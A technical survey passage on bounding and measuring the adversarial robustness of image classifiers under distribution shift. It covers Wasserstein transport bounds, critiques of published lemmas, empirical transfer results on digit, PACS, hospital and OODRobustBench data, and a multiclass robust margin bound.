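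Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs no more samples than standard learning to reach a given excess risk over $R^*$. However, $R^*$ itself rises with $\varepsilon$, and the result does not rule out that robust learning needs more samples for particular distributions, such as a pair of Gaussians.

Improper learning is hard to combine with the source-to-target bounds, because the discrepancy covers only pairs of classifiers in $H$, and the learner may output a vote outside $H$. Adding all the votes to the class would solve this problem but could increase the discrepancy.

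## A target that lies within the perturbation ball of the source

One way to bound robust risk on the target is to treat the shift as a perturbation. If every target input is a slightly altered source input, a classifier that withstands the shift and the adversarial perturbation combined on the source also withstands the adversarial perturbation on the target. The bound does not depend on a hypothesis class, so it also covers majority votes that lie outside $H$.

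### Moving a distribution point by point

A *coupling* of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of pairs $(x,z)$ in which $x$ follows $P$ and $z$ follows $Q$. It works as a transport plan: the pair $(x,z)$ means that some probability at $x$ travels to $z$. The *∞-Wasserstein distance* is the longest journey under the best plan,

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\|x-z\|_\infty ,$$

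where $\pi$ ranges over all couplings and the essential supremum ignores pairs of total probability zero. The distance is at most $r$ exactly when some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any input by more than $r$ in any coordinate.

Robust risk has an exact description in these terms. Attach its label to every source input and move the inputs by at most $\varepsilon$, each keeping its label. Let $S'$ be any labelled distribution that can result. Then, writing the budget as a superscript,

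$$\tilde R^{\,\varepsilon}_S(h)=\sup_{S'}R_{S'}(h).$$

The adversary who perturbs single inputs and the adversary who replaces the whole distribution can therefore cause the same maximum error. Moving an input can cause an error only if the ball around its original position contains a point that $h$ mislabels, so no plan gives an error above the robust risk. A plan attains the robust risk by moving every vulnerable input to such a point and leaving the others alone.

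This argument assumes without proof that the chosen points form a distribution, which requires the choice to be a measurable function of the input. Even the set of vulnerable inputs may not be Borel when the classifier's decision region is. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) supply the missing step, proving that the equality holds in $\mathbb R^d$ under any norm for every Lebesgue measurable decision region. They also extend it to general losses.

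In the running example, the worst plan for the true threshold moves the inputs between 0.45 and 0.50, which have label 0, to the right by 0.05, and the inputs between 0.50 and 0.55, which have label 1, to the left by 0.05. The two groups swap places, so the inputs as a whole are still uniform on $[0,1]$. The classifier now errs on all the moved inputs, which gives the error of 0.10 computed before.

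### Adding the shift to the budget

Suppose a coupling pairs each labelled source example $(x,y)$ with a target example $(z,y)$ that has the same label and satisfies $\|x-z\|_\infty\le r$. Then every classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\tilde R^{\,\varepsilon}_T(h)\;\le\;\tilde R^{\,\varepsilon+r}_S(h).$$

For the proof, take one such pair and suppose the adversary succeeds on the target, so that some $x'$ in $B_\varepsilon(z)$ has $h(x')\neq y$. By the triangle inequality,

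$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\|x'-z\|_\infty+\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon+r .$$

An adversary who starts from the source input $x$ with budget $\varepsilon+r$ can therefore also reach $x'$, which causes an error because the label is the same. Taking probabilities over the coupling gives the result.

The discrepancy and the ideal joint loss do not appear. The assumption of a label-preserving coupling does the work of both.

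When the source and target coincide, $r=0$ and the bound equals the robust risk. In the running example, the bound for the true threshold is 0.10, which is tight.

Shifting the target right by 0.03 makes it uniform on $[0.03,1.03]$ and moves its label switch to 0.53. Pairing $x$ with $x+0.03$ preserves every label, so $r=0.03$. For the classifier $h_{0.5}$, the source robust risk at budget 0.08 is 0.16, because the adversary succeeds between 0.42 and 0.58. The target robust risk at budget 0.05 is only 0.10, because the adversary succeeds on inputs from 0.45 to 0.53, which have label 0, and from 0.53 to 0.55, which have label 1.

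The difference of 0.06 arises because the bound allows for every target within 0.03 of the source. In one such target, the inputs with label 0 are shifted to the right and those with label 1 to the left, and $h_{0.5}$ does have robust risk 0.16. In general, if a source input has a bad point within $\varepsilon+r$ of it, moving the input a fraction $r/(\varepsilon+r)$ of the way towards that point leaves a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, which the adversary can cover. Some target therefore attains the bound, so it cannot be improved by someone who knows only $r$.

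A few examples that travel further, or change their label, need not ruin the guarantee. If they make up a fraction $\eta$ of the coupling, the proof works for all the others and

$$\tilde R^{\,\varepsilon}_T(h)\le\tilde R^{\,\varepsilon+r}_S(h)+\eta .$$

With $r=0$, the smallest possible $\eta$ is the total variation distance between the labelled distributions, so this version includes the kind of crude bound that Ben-David and colleagues rejected. Setting $r=0$ can still give the tighter bound. If the target is still uniform on $[0.03,1.03]$ but its label switches at 0.5, as on the source, then label 0 has probability 0.47 on the target and 0.50 on the source. No coupling can then preserve all labels, however far it moves the inputs. Pairing $x$ with $x+0.03$ gives a bound of $0.16+0.03=0.19$. Leaving the overlapping 97% of the distribution in place and counting the other 3% in $\eta$ gives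 $0.10+0.03=0.13$. The true value for $h_{0.5}$ is 0.10.

The right-hand side involves only the source, where labels are available, so the single-domain results apply to it with $\varepsilon+r$ in place of $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier, the dimension enters through $(\varepsilon+r)\,d^{1/q}$. In the earlier case of 784 pixels, 7,438 examples and weights of Euclidean norm at most 1, with $\varepsilon=8/255$, a shift of $r=8/255$ doubles the extra complexity term from 0.005 to 0.010. It also doubles the margin lost by the classifier with equal weights, from 0.88 to 1.76.

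### Which shifts are small enough

A camera that brightens every pixel by three intensity levels produces a shift of $r=3/255$. A classifier that is robust at 11/255 on the original images is then robust at 8/255 on the brighter ones, as long as no pixel needs clipping.

Few natural shifts are so uniform. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image moves, on average, about five of the 3,072 coordinates by more than 8/255, and nearly every image has at least one such coordinate. A person would hardly see the noise. Sliding a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white along the edges of the strokes, so $r$ comes close to 1 although the digit looks the same.

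Between MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the gap is much larger. An MNIST image is mostly pure black, whereas the wall behind a house number may be mid-grey, about 0.5 away on the $[0,1]$ scale. At a total budget of 0.5, an adversary can turn any image whatsoever into a uniform grey one. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is wrong for every other class, so with ten equally common classes the source robust risk is at least 0.9. The inequality remains true and tells the user almost nothing. (Deng and colleagues measured a robust error of 85.4% on SVHN for a network that they had trained adversarially on MNIST.)

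Another limit applies well below 0.5. Pydi and Jog note that this kind of robust risk can be zero only if inputs of different classes lie at least twice the budget apart. Transfer without loss therefore requires source classes to be at least $2(\varepsilon+r)$ apart.

The learner also has to know $r$. Unlabelled samples are not enough to determine it, since $W_\infty$ depends on the largest distance that the transport plan moves any input, and a rare group of distant target inputs may be missing from any finite sample. The fraction $\eta$ can account for such a group, but $\eta$ cannot be estimated from inputs alone either, because the plan has to preserve labels. In the running example, the target whose two groups have swapped places is at distance 0 from the source when only the inputs are compared.

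### Clean accuracy on the target

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ in the budget argument gives $R_T(h)\le\tilde R^{\,r}_S(h)$, so the clean risk on any target within distance $r$ of the source is at most the robust risk on the source at radius $r$. This makes precise the common claim that adversarial training helps a model on new domains even when nobody attacks it there.

Deng and colleagues try to explain the claim without requiring the domains to be close. Their lemma concerns linear classifiers with two labels on a finite set of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and a labelling function that all domains share. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the source and target probabilities of $x_i$, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if $h$ errs on $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

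$$R_T(h)\le\tilde R_S(h)+V^*,\qquad V^*=\min_{\tilde\ell}\Big|\sum_i p_i\tilde\ell_i-\sum_i q_i\ell_i\Big| .$$

Each $\tilde\ell_i$ is 0 or 1. It must equal $\ell_i$ unless the adversary can flip the classifier's output at $x_i$, which requires $|\langle w,x_i\rangle|\le\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Finding $V^*$ is a form of the subset-sum problem, in which one chooses some of the source probabilities so that their total is as close as possible to a given number. Problems of this kind are NP-complete.

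The proof uses the fact that no perturbation within the budget can raise the source error above the robust risk $\tilde R_S(h)$. Therefore $R_T(h)-\tilde R_S(h)$ is at most the target's clean risk minus the perturbed source error. The lemma takes the perturbation that makes this difference smallest in absolute value.

Deng and colleagues correctly conclude that a larger $\varepsilon$ lets the adversary flip more inputs, which lowers $V^*$. But a larger $\varepsilon$ also raises $\tilde R_S(h)$, so the sum need not fall. Their further conclusion, that ordinary training ($\varepsilon=0$) comes with a looser guarantee, therefore does not follow.

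A variant of the running example shows both effects. Let the source be uniform on $[0,1]$ and the target uniform on $[0.4,0.6]$, with the true label switching at 0.5 on both. The lemma assumes finitely many inputs and no offset in the classifier, but its proof also works here. The classifier $h_{0.53}$ misclassifies inputs between 0.50 and 0.53, so its clean risk is 0.03 on the source and 0.15 on the target.

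| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Source robust risk | Residual $V^*$ | Bound on the target's clean risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The bound starts at the correct value and can only get worse, because the subset sum has to approach $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$, which is the target's clean risk. The largest source error the adversary can produce is $\tilde R_S(h)$. If the target risk exceeds it, then $V^*=R_T(h)-\tilde R_S(h)$, and the lemma reduces to $R_T(h)\le R_T(h)$. If the target risk does not exceed it, the lemma holds without $V^*$. Computing the residual $V^*$ requires the target labels, and anyone who has those can measure the target risk directly.

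If a given classifier does at least as badly on the target as on the source, and no input lies on the decision boundary, the bound with $\varepsilon=0$ is already exact, so no positive budget can improve on it. In the original running example, the true threshold has a clean target risk of 0, and its bound is 0 at $\varepsilon=0$ and 0.10 at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

The printed lemma also defines the set of flippable inputs by a condition on all weight vectors, but the proof uses only the given classifier. By the norm duality used for linear margins, an input meets the literal condition only if none of its coordinates exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, so the only images that qualify are nearly black.

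The lemma also does not imply that adversarial training lowers target risk, because it compares perturbation budgets for one fixed classifier, while the claim compares an adversarially trained classifier with an ordinarily trained one. In Deng and colleagues' own measurements on five digit datasets, adversarial training raised clean accuracy on the target domain in 10 of 20 source-target pairs. All four pairs with MNIST as the source improved, but the other 16 lost 1.4 percentage points on average.

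### A guarantee from the training sample

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, return to targets near the source and ask what a learner can conclude from training data alone. They require the loss to change by at most $\kappa$, on average over the $n$ training inputs, when an adversary moves each input by up to $2r$ in the ℓ∞ norm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst risk over all distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ of the source then differs from the average training loss by at most

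$$\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $M$ bounds the loss, $d$ is the input dimension and $D$ is the ℓ1 diameter of the set of possible inputs. Adversarial training supplies the first term: if the average worst-case training loss is at most $e$, the condition holds with $\kappa=2e$.

Yi and colleagues point out that the bound does not depend on the size of the model, unlike bounds based on Rademacher complexity. However, it depends very heavily on the input space. For greyscale images of 784 pixels, $D$ can be 784, and at $r=8/255$ the exponent is about 1.6 million. The second term then drops below $M$ only when $n$ has about five million digits. At $r=1$, where a perturbation can turn any image into any other, $n$ still needs about five thousand digits. Even in one dimension, on the unit interval with $r=0.05$, the expression contains $2^{801}$, although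 twenty intervals of length 0.05 cover the whole input space.

Yi and colleagues also say that the bounds become vacuous for distant targets such as ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions of the objects in ImageNet photographs. The numbers above show that the bounds are no better for small $r$, because the sampling term becomes very large even though the shift is mild.

They summarise the excess risk after $T$ training steps as order $1/\sqrt n+1/T$, up to logarithmic factors, which hides the exponential factor in a constant. The $1/T$ term relies on further assumptions, including that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. This fails even for logistic regression, whose loss is convex in the perturbation.

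In their experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet improved accuracy on artificially corrupted versions of those data sets. This supports the claim about clean accuracy for one family of shifts. However, the theorem cannot explain the improvement quantitatively with a sampling term of that size.

### Average movement and the choice of radius

A single distant input can make $W_\infty$ large. The type-1 Wasserstein distance $W_1$ avoids this by averaging the distances that inputs move instead of taking the largest. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, averaging over the best coupling shows that the target risk is at most the source risk plus $L\,W_1(S,T)$. The 0–1 loss has no finite $L$, so the bound needs a continuous substitute such as the ramp loss.

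*Distributionally robust optimisation* minimises the worst expected loss over a ball of distributions around the training sample. With a $W_\infty$ ball and fixed labels, this is adversarial training. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017), by Lee and Raginsky, studies worst-case learning over Wasserstein balls. The worst-case loss is relevant to domain adaptation because it is an upper bound on the target loss when the ball is large enough to contain the target.

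Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, object that Lee and Raginsky measure the regret against the best worst-case performance over the ball, which does not show how the learned model fares on one particular target. They bound the excess loss on that target instead, and compare robust methods with *empirical risk minimisation*, which simply minimises the average training loss. For the latter, the shift contributes $L\,W_1(S,T)$. For distributionally robust optimisation with radius $r$, it contributes

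$$L\cdot\inf_{P:\,W_1(P,S)\le r}W_1(P,T)\;+\;\Lambda_r ,$$

where $\Lambda_r$ is the increase in loss that the best source model suffers on the worst distribution in the ball. Both bounds also contain a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the difference between the best achievable losses on source and target.

A larger radius brings the ball closer to the target but raises $\Lambda_r$. As long as the target lies outside the ball, the first term falls by at most $Lr$, so the robust bound is smaller only if $\Lambda_r<Lr$. The best source model must therefore be less sensitive to perturbation than the class-wide constant $L$ allows.

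Distributionally robust training may do no better than ordinary training even when the target lies within the perturbation ball. In an example from Li and colleagues, the loss of a decision $x$ in $[0,1]$ at a data point $z$ is $|1-xz|$, and all the source data lie at $z=1$. Ordinary training chooses $x=1$, and so does the robust method for every radius $r<1$. If the target lies at $z=a$, the shift term is $|a-1|$ for ordinary training and $\max(|a-1|,r)$ for the robust method. The robust bound is therefore never smaller, and the two methods have the same target loss.

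A third method, *robust satisficing*, does change the decision. It allows the training loss to exceed its minimum by up to a tolerance $\tau$ so that the loss grows as slowly as possible with distance from the training distribution. In the same example with $\tau=0.6$, it gives $x=0.4$. If the target lies at 3, the loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for ordinary training. If the target lies at 0.5, the loss is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. Robustness lowers the target loss only when the shift is large enough and goes in a suitable direction.

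Li and colleagues therefore assume that the user knows something about the shift. If the user knows the distance of the shift but not its direction, distributionally robust optimisation has the better bound, up to sampling error. If the user knows the direction but underestimates the distance by enough, robust satisficing has the better bound. Their applications are inventory problems with continuous losses, so the ranking does not carry over directly to classification under attack.

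Unlabelled target inputs can supply a radius under stronger assumptions. Awad and Atia (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation*, avoid Wasserstein balls because their radius has to grow with the dimension to certify performance on new data. They use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of two distributions after a kernel has mapped the inputs into a space of functions. They reweight the labelled source sample to resemble the target and draw a ball around it with radius

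$$\sqrt K\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2}{n_S}+\frac1{n_T}}+\sqrt{\frac1{n_T}}\right)\left(1+\sqrt{2\log\tfrac1\delta}\right),$$

where $K$ bounds the kernel, $B$ bounds the weights, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the sample sizes. The target lies in the ball with probability at least $1-2\delta$. (The theorem states $1-\delta$, but the proof combines two events that each have that probability.) With $K=B=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 inputs from each domain, the radius is 0.083 in any dimension.

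The method assumes that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both domains, and that every target input could also have come from the source. MNIST and SVHN violate the second assumption. The method also requires the loss to belong to the kernel's function space, which rules out the 0–1 loss for the usual continuous kernels.

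## Robust accuracy measured on a new domain without adaptation

The guarantees for target domains close to the source are almost uninformative about a shift as large as the one from MNIST to SVHN, so robust accuracy under such a shift can only be found by experiment. The simplest experiment is to train a model adversarially on one domain and attack it on another. Training uses no target inputs.

### Transfer between five digit datasets

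Deng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on each of five sets of digit images and tested it on all five. The sets were MNIST, SVHN, USPS (handwritten digits, like MNIST), SynthDigits (computer-generated digits) and MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured photographic backgrounds). Each set had 7,438 images of 28 by 28 pixels, so sample size cannot explain differences in the results. In both training and testing, the attack took seven gradient steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

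The table gives the clean accuracy and then the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, in per cent.

| Trained on | MNIST | SVHN | USPS | SynthDigits | MNIST-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 / 98.3 | 19.4 / 14.6 | 59.7 / 38.8 | 32.2 / 17.3 | 49.5 / 31.9 |
| SVHN | 56.2 / 46.6 | 76.2 / 42.6 | 66.8 / 51.3 | 78.9 / 60.2 | 43.3 / 18.0 |
| USPS | 72.3 / 65.6 | 9.7 / 5.3 | 98.9 / 97.5 | 30.1 / 16.8 | 24.1 / 15.4 |
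| SynthDigits | 84.9 / 75.6 | 64.1 / 17.9 | 82.6 / 64.8 | 95.6 / 84.8 | 58.0 / 25.8 |
| MNIST-M | 96.9 / 94.5 | 26.9 / 11.5 | 66.5 / 46.8 | 46.4 / 25.4 | 93.0 / 76.8 |

When the MNIST network is tested on SVHN, its clean accuracy falls from 99.0% to 19.4% and its robust accuracy from 98.3% to 14.6%. The drop in robust accuracy is about four points larger. Robust accuracy falls further than clean accuracy in 13 of the 20 transfers, and Deng and colleagues conclude that robustness is harder to transfer than accuracy.

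The other seven transfers do not fit this pattern. From MNIST-M to SVHN, robust accuracy falls by 65.3 points and clean accuracy by 66.1. The table has one number per pair and no spread over repeated runs, so the 0.8-point difference may be chance. From SVHN to SynthDigits, robust accuracy rises from 42.6% to 60.2%, while clean accuracy rises by only 2.7 points. Robust accuracy also rises from MNIST-M to MNIST, from SVHN to MNIST, and from SVHN to USPS, though clean accuracy falls in the last two cases.

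Deng and colleagues suggest that a network learns more robust features from a more complicated source, but they do not test this. Their results could have a simpler explanation: the same perturbation budget does less damage on some datasets than on others. Networks tested on the dataset they were trained on have a robust accuracy of 98.3% on MNIST and 84.8% on SynthDigits, but only 42.6% on SVHN. Even a network trained without adversarial examples had 95.9% accuracy on MNIST under attack. A network trained on SVHN therefore has an easier task when it is tested on SynthDigits.

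A fairer comparison is with a network trained on the target itself. On SynthDigits, the network trained on SVHN has 24.6 points less robust accuracy and 16.7 points less clean accuracy than the network trained on SynthDigits. By this measure, all 20 transfers lose robust accuracy, and 16 of them lose more robust accuracy than clean accuracy. Three of the four exceptions have SVHN as the target, where even the network trained on SVHN has only 42.6% robust accuracy, which limits the possible loss.

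### Floor effects

A drop in robust accuracy cannot exceed the robust accuracy on the original domain. The clearest example is the network that Deng and colleagues trained on MNIST-M without adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy falls from 94.1% on MNIST-M to 33.9% on SVHN, a drop of 60.2 points. Its robust accuracy falls from 28.5% to 0.0%, which is a smaller drop of 28.5 points even though no robustness is left.

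With ten classes, a classifier that always predicts the most common class has a robust accuracy of at least 10%, and robust accuracy below this level has no practical meaning. The MNIST network's 14.6% on SVHN is barely above this level, and the USPS network's 5.3% is below it.

The following ratio separates the damage done by the attack from the damage done by the shift. Every image that survives the attack is also one that the network classifies correctly without it, so the fraction of correct answers that the attack destroys is

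$$\text{flip rate}=1-\frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}} .$$

From MNIST to SVHN, the flip rate rises from 0.7% to 25%. From MNIST-M to SVHN, it rises from 17% to 57%, although the two drops in accuracy were almost equal. It rises in 15 of the 20 transfers and falls in the other five. The flip rate is less informative when clean accuracy is close to 10%, because it is then computed from few images, many of them classified correctly by chance.

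### Several source domains and one unseen target

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) conclude more optimistically that robustness does generalise to unseen domains. Their setting is easier because they train on several domains at once and hold one back as the target, start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and mainly use a perturbation budget of 2/255. Their datasets include PACS, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and CAMELYON17, which contains tissue images from five hospitals for tumour detection.

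The table shows their results for networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. All numbers are percentages, with the source domain listed first.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8 → 75.3 | 76.0 → 56.7 | 18 → 25 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0 → 52.2 | 52.3 → 34.0 | 27 → 35 |
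| VLCS | 79.7 → 69.2 | 58.8 → 47.1 | 26 → 32 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 → 27.5 | 52.9 → 4.0 | 26 → 86 |
| CAMELYON17 | 95.3 → 91.4 | 83.3 → 61.0 | 13 → 33 |

On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, clean and robust accuracy fall by similar amounts, and the flip rate rises by only 6 or 7 points, so the optimistic conclusion is fair for these three datasets. On TerraIncognita, which consists of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras in different places, almost no robustness remains.

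In the new hospital, clean accuracy falls by four points and robust accuracy by 22, to 61.0%. The task has only two answers, so a classifier that always gives the more common one has a robust accuracy of at least 50%. The 61.0% is not far above that, although Alhamoud and colleagues call the result promising. The hospital data are better evidence than the digits that a model can lose robustness while keeping most of its accuracy, because clean accuracy hardly changes.

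Models that were more robust on the source were mostly more robust on the target too. Alhamoud and colleagues compared their mixed training with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output under attack. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, TRADES was more robust on both source and target for all five datasets. The exception was OfficeHome at 4/255, where TRADES was less robust than mixed training on the source (39.0% against 41.8%) but more robust on the target (26.4% against 25.2%). Both differences are within the spread between runs.

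Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the target domain in all five datasets, for example from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS. This counts against the claim that it generally helps a model on new domains. Wang, Pan and Wang give a possible reason in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They argue that adversarial training may make a model rely more on spurious features, which harms its performance on some under-represented groups.

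### Certified robustness and visual similarity

Attacks can miss perturbations that cause errors, so Alhamoud and colleagues also use *randomised smoothing*, which comes with a guarantee. The method classifies many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability $p$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation of Euclidean length below the certified radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On PACS, the average certified radius was only about 6% smaller on the unseen domain. Certified accuracy fell about four times as much in the new hospital as on PACS.

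The method computes the radius at the target image itself, so its guarantee that the answer stays the same does not depend on any similarity between the domains. The shift affects only the size of the radius and whether the answer is right. Alhamoud and colleagues describe their average as covering correctly classified images, which would leave out the images on which the shift causes an error. The radius is also Euclidean, and for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees robustness only to an ℓ∞ budget of 1/388, less than one intensity level.

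They also examined whether visual similarity between domains predicts how much certified robustness carries over. They measured similarity by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of neural-network features from two sets of images. Among the four PACS domains, photographs were the furthest from the other three. Yet photographs were also the best target, with a larger average certified radius against horizontal and vertical shifts than the source had. Four targets are few for a claim about correlation, and the published comparison covers certificates rather than attacks. The result also does not count against the HΔH discrepancy, because the Fréchet distance ignores the classifiers in $H$. Ben-David and colleagues rejected total variation partly for the same reason.

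### 706 models under 23 shifts

In a much larger comparison, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, mostly trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. Eight of the 23 distribution shifts are other collections of images with the same classes, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The other 15 are artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

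On average, robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models and by 27 for ImageNet models. The CIFAR-10 models lost much more under some shifts, including 38 points on CIFAR10-R, which contains artistic renditions, and 30 under fog. With one training method, robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9.

For most shifts, a linear fit on the models' robust accuracy on the source data explained more than 90% of the variation in their robust accuracy on the shifted data ($R^2>0.9$). According to the OODRobustBench website, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) had seen such a trend earlier in *RobustBench*, but only for three CIFAR-10 shifts and 39 models with similar architectures.

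The line fits less well for CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A (a set of difficult photographs), noise, fog and contrast, and the fit worsens when Li and colleagues leave out the weaker models. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the wide range in model quality, and the line is least reliable for choosing among the best models. Clean accuracy cannot replace robust accuracy as the predictor. CARD-Deck, then the leading model for corrupted images on RobustBench, kept 83.5% clean accuracy under the CIFAR-10 shifts but had 0.5% robust accuracy.

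Li and colleagues also conclude that progress on the source brings diminishing returns, because more robust models lose more under shift. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, the most robust model's robust accuracy fell by 26.3 points, from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the least robust model's fell by 18.0 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the most robust model kept a larger share of its robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58%. Its larger absolute loss only means that each additional point of robust accuracy on the source brought less than one point under shift. Between these two models, it still brought 0.70 points. For fog on ImageNet, the slope of the fitted line is only about 0.1, so the gains under shift are small.

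Extending the fitted lines to a model with perfect robust accuracy on the source gives a ceiling of 66% under shift for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, this extrapolates 29 points beyond the best model of 2023. The ceiling applies only to methods whose results follow the fitted lines.

To find methods that depart from the line, Li and colleagues measure how far a model's robust accuracy under shift exceeds the value the line predicts. They adapted this measure from *effective robustness*, which *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applies to clean accuracy. It avoids the problem with absolute drops because it compares each model with others of the same source robustness. None of the 16 defences compared on CIFAR-10 exceeded the line by more than 2.6 points.

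### Comparison with the bounds

Models with higher source robustness mostly do better on the target, which agrees with the bounds that fall as the source's robust risk falls. The attack usually makes a larger share of correct predictions wrong on a new domain, as one would expect if a perturbation increases the discrepancy. Deng and colleagues explain the larger robust drops by the higher Rademacher complexity of pairs of perturbed classifiers, but this complexity governs how accurately the discrepancy can be estimated from a sample and does not by itself create a difference between two test sets.

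They also report that a stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the drop for linear classifiers trained on MNIST. But their figure shows only the drops, and a drop would also shrink if the penalty lowered robust accuracy on MNIST itself.

The bounds cannot explain why transfer is much easier in one direction than the other. Robust accuracy falls by 66.9 points from SynthDigits to SVHN but rises by 17.6 points in the opposite direction. Neither the discrepancy nor the ideal joint loss in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues depends on the direction of transfer. This makes the bound useless for some pairs, such as MNIST and SVHN. The adversarially trained MNIST network's clean error rises from 1.0% on MNIST to 80.6% on SVHN, so the two terms must add up to at least 0.796. The adversarially trained SVHN network has a clean error of 23.8% on SVHN, so the bound on its MNIST error is at least 1.03, while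 its actual error is 43.8%.

The bounds also do not predict the linear trend. For a fixed class $H$ that contains all the models, the discrepancy and the ideal joint loss are the same for each model, so the bound guarantees that robust accuracy on the target is at least the source value minus a constant. This lower bound is a line of slope 1, and the constant must be at least as large as the largest drop in robust accuracy for any model. The measured slopes of 0.7 and 0.1 are properties of the models that current training methods produce, whereas the bound applies equally to every model in $H$.

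Li and colleagues found a similar regularity in how often two robust models agree under attack. Agreement on the source predicted agreement on the target with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 (a newer test set for CIFAR-10) and 0.95 for impulse noise. The HΔH discrepancy does not account for this regularity, because its supremum includes pairs of classifiers that no training method would produce.

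## A margin bound for many classes, with a local Lipschitz term

The argument that keeps the ideal joint loss clean also works for more than two classes. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses it to extend a clean-risk bound from *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019).

### Scores, margins and the bound without an adversary

A classifier for $C$ classes usually computes one score per class and outputs the label with the highest score. Write $f_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$, $h_f(x)$ for the resulting label and $F$ for the class of score functions. The margin at an input $x$ with label $y$ then becomes the lead of that label over its best competitor,

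$$M_f(x,y)=f_y(x)-\max_{c\neq y}f_c(x).$$

As before, the ramp loss $\Phi_\rho$ falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\rho$, so it is never below the 0–1 loss. Let $R^\rho_S(f)$ and $R^\rho_T(f)$ be the expected ramp losses on clean source and target inputs.

The margin loss is not symmetric, so the bound of Mansour and colleagues does not cover it. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that does, and they avoid the supremum over pairs of hypotheses by fixing one member of the pair to be the trained $f$:

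$$R_T(f)\le R^\rho_S(f)+d^\rho_f(S,T)+\lambda_\rho,\qquad \lambda_\rho=\min_{g\in F}\,[R^\rho_S(g)+R^\rho_T(g)].$$

Here $d^\rho_f$ is the largest amount, over all $f'$ in $F$, by which the margin loss between $f$ and $f'$ is higher on the target than on the source. (They halve the margin, so a ramp of width $\rho$ in their notation has width $2\rho$ in that of Yang and colleagues.)

### Attacking one model while another supplies the label

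The *robust margin disparity* of Yang and colleagues is

$$\tilde D^\rho_T(f',f)=\mathbb E_{x\sim T}\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\Phi_\rho\big(M_f(x',h_{f'}(x))\big).$$

The model $f'$ labels the clean input, and the adversary then perturbs the input to push $f$'s output away from that label. Without the maximum, this becomes the clean disparity $D^\rho_T(f',f)$. Zhang and colleagues reverse these roles, with $f$ supplying the label and $f'$ the scores. Yang and colleagues need the swap because they want to bound the robust risk of $f$.

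Let $f^*$ be the score function that attains $\lambda_\rho$. If the adversary finds an $x'$ with $h_f(x')\neq y$, then either $h_f(x')\neq h_{f^*}(x)$ or $h_{f^*}(x)\neq y$. Since the ramp loss is at least the 0–1 loss,

$$\tilde R_T(f)\le \tilde D^\rho_T(f^*,f)+R^\rho_T(f^*).$$

The source enters through a second inequality, which involves no adversary:

$$D^\rho_S(f^*,f)\le R^\rho_S(f^*)+R^\rho_S(f).$$

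If either model errs at $x$, the right-hand side is at least 1 there. If both are right, the label from $f^*$ is the true one, and the left-hand side equals the loss of $f$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\tilde R_T(f)\le R^\rho_S(f)+\big[\tilde D^\rho_T(f^*,f)-D^\rho_S(f^*,f)\big]+\lambda_\rho .$$

The function $f^*$ is unknown without target labels, so the last step replaces the bracket with its supremum over all $f'$ in $F$. This supremum is the *robust margin disparity discrepancy*, $\tilde d^\rho_f(S,T)$.

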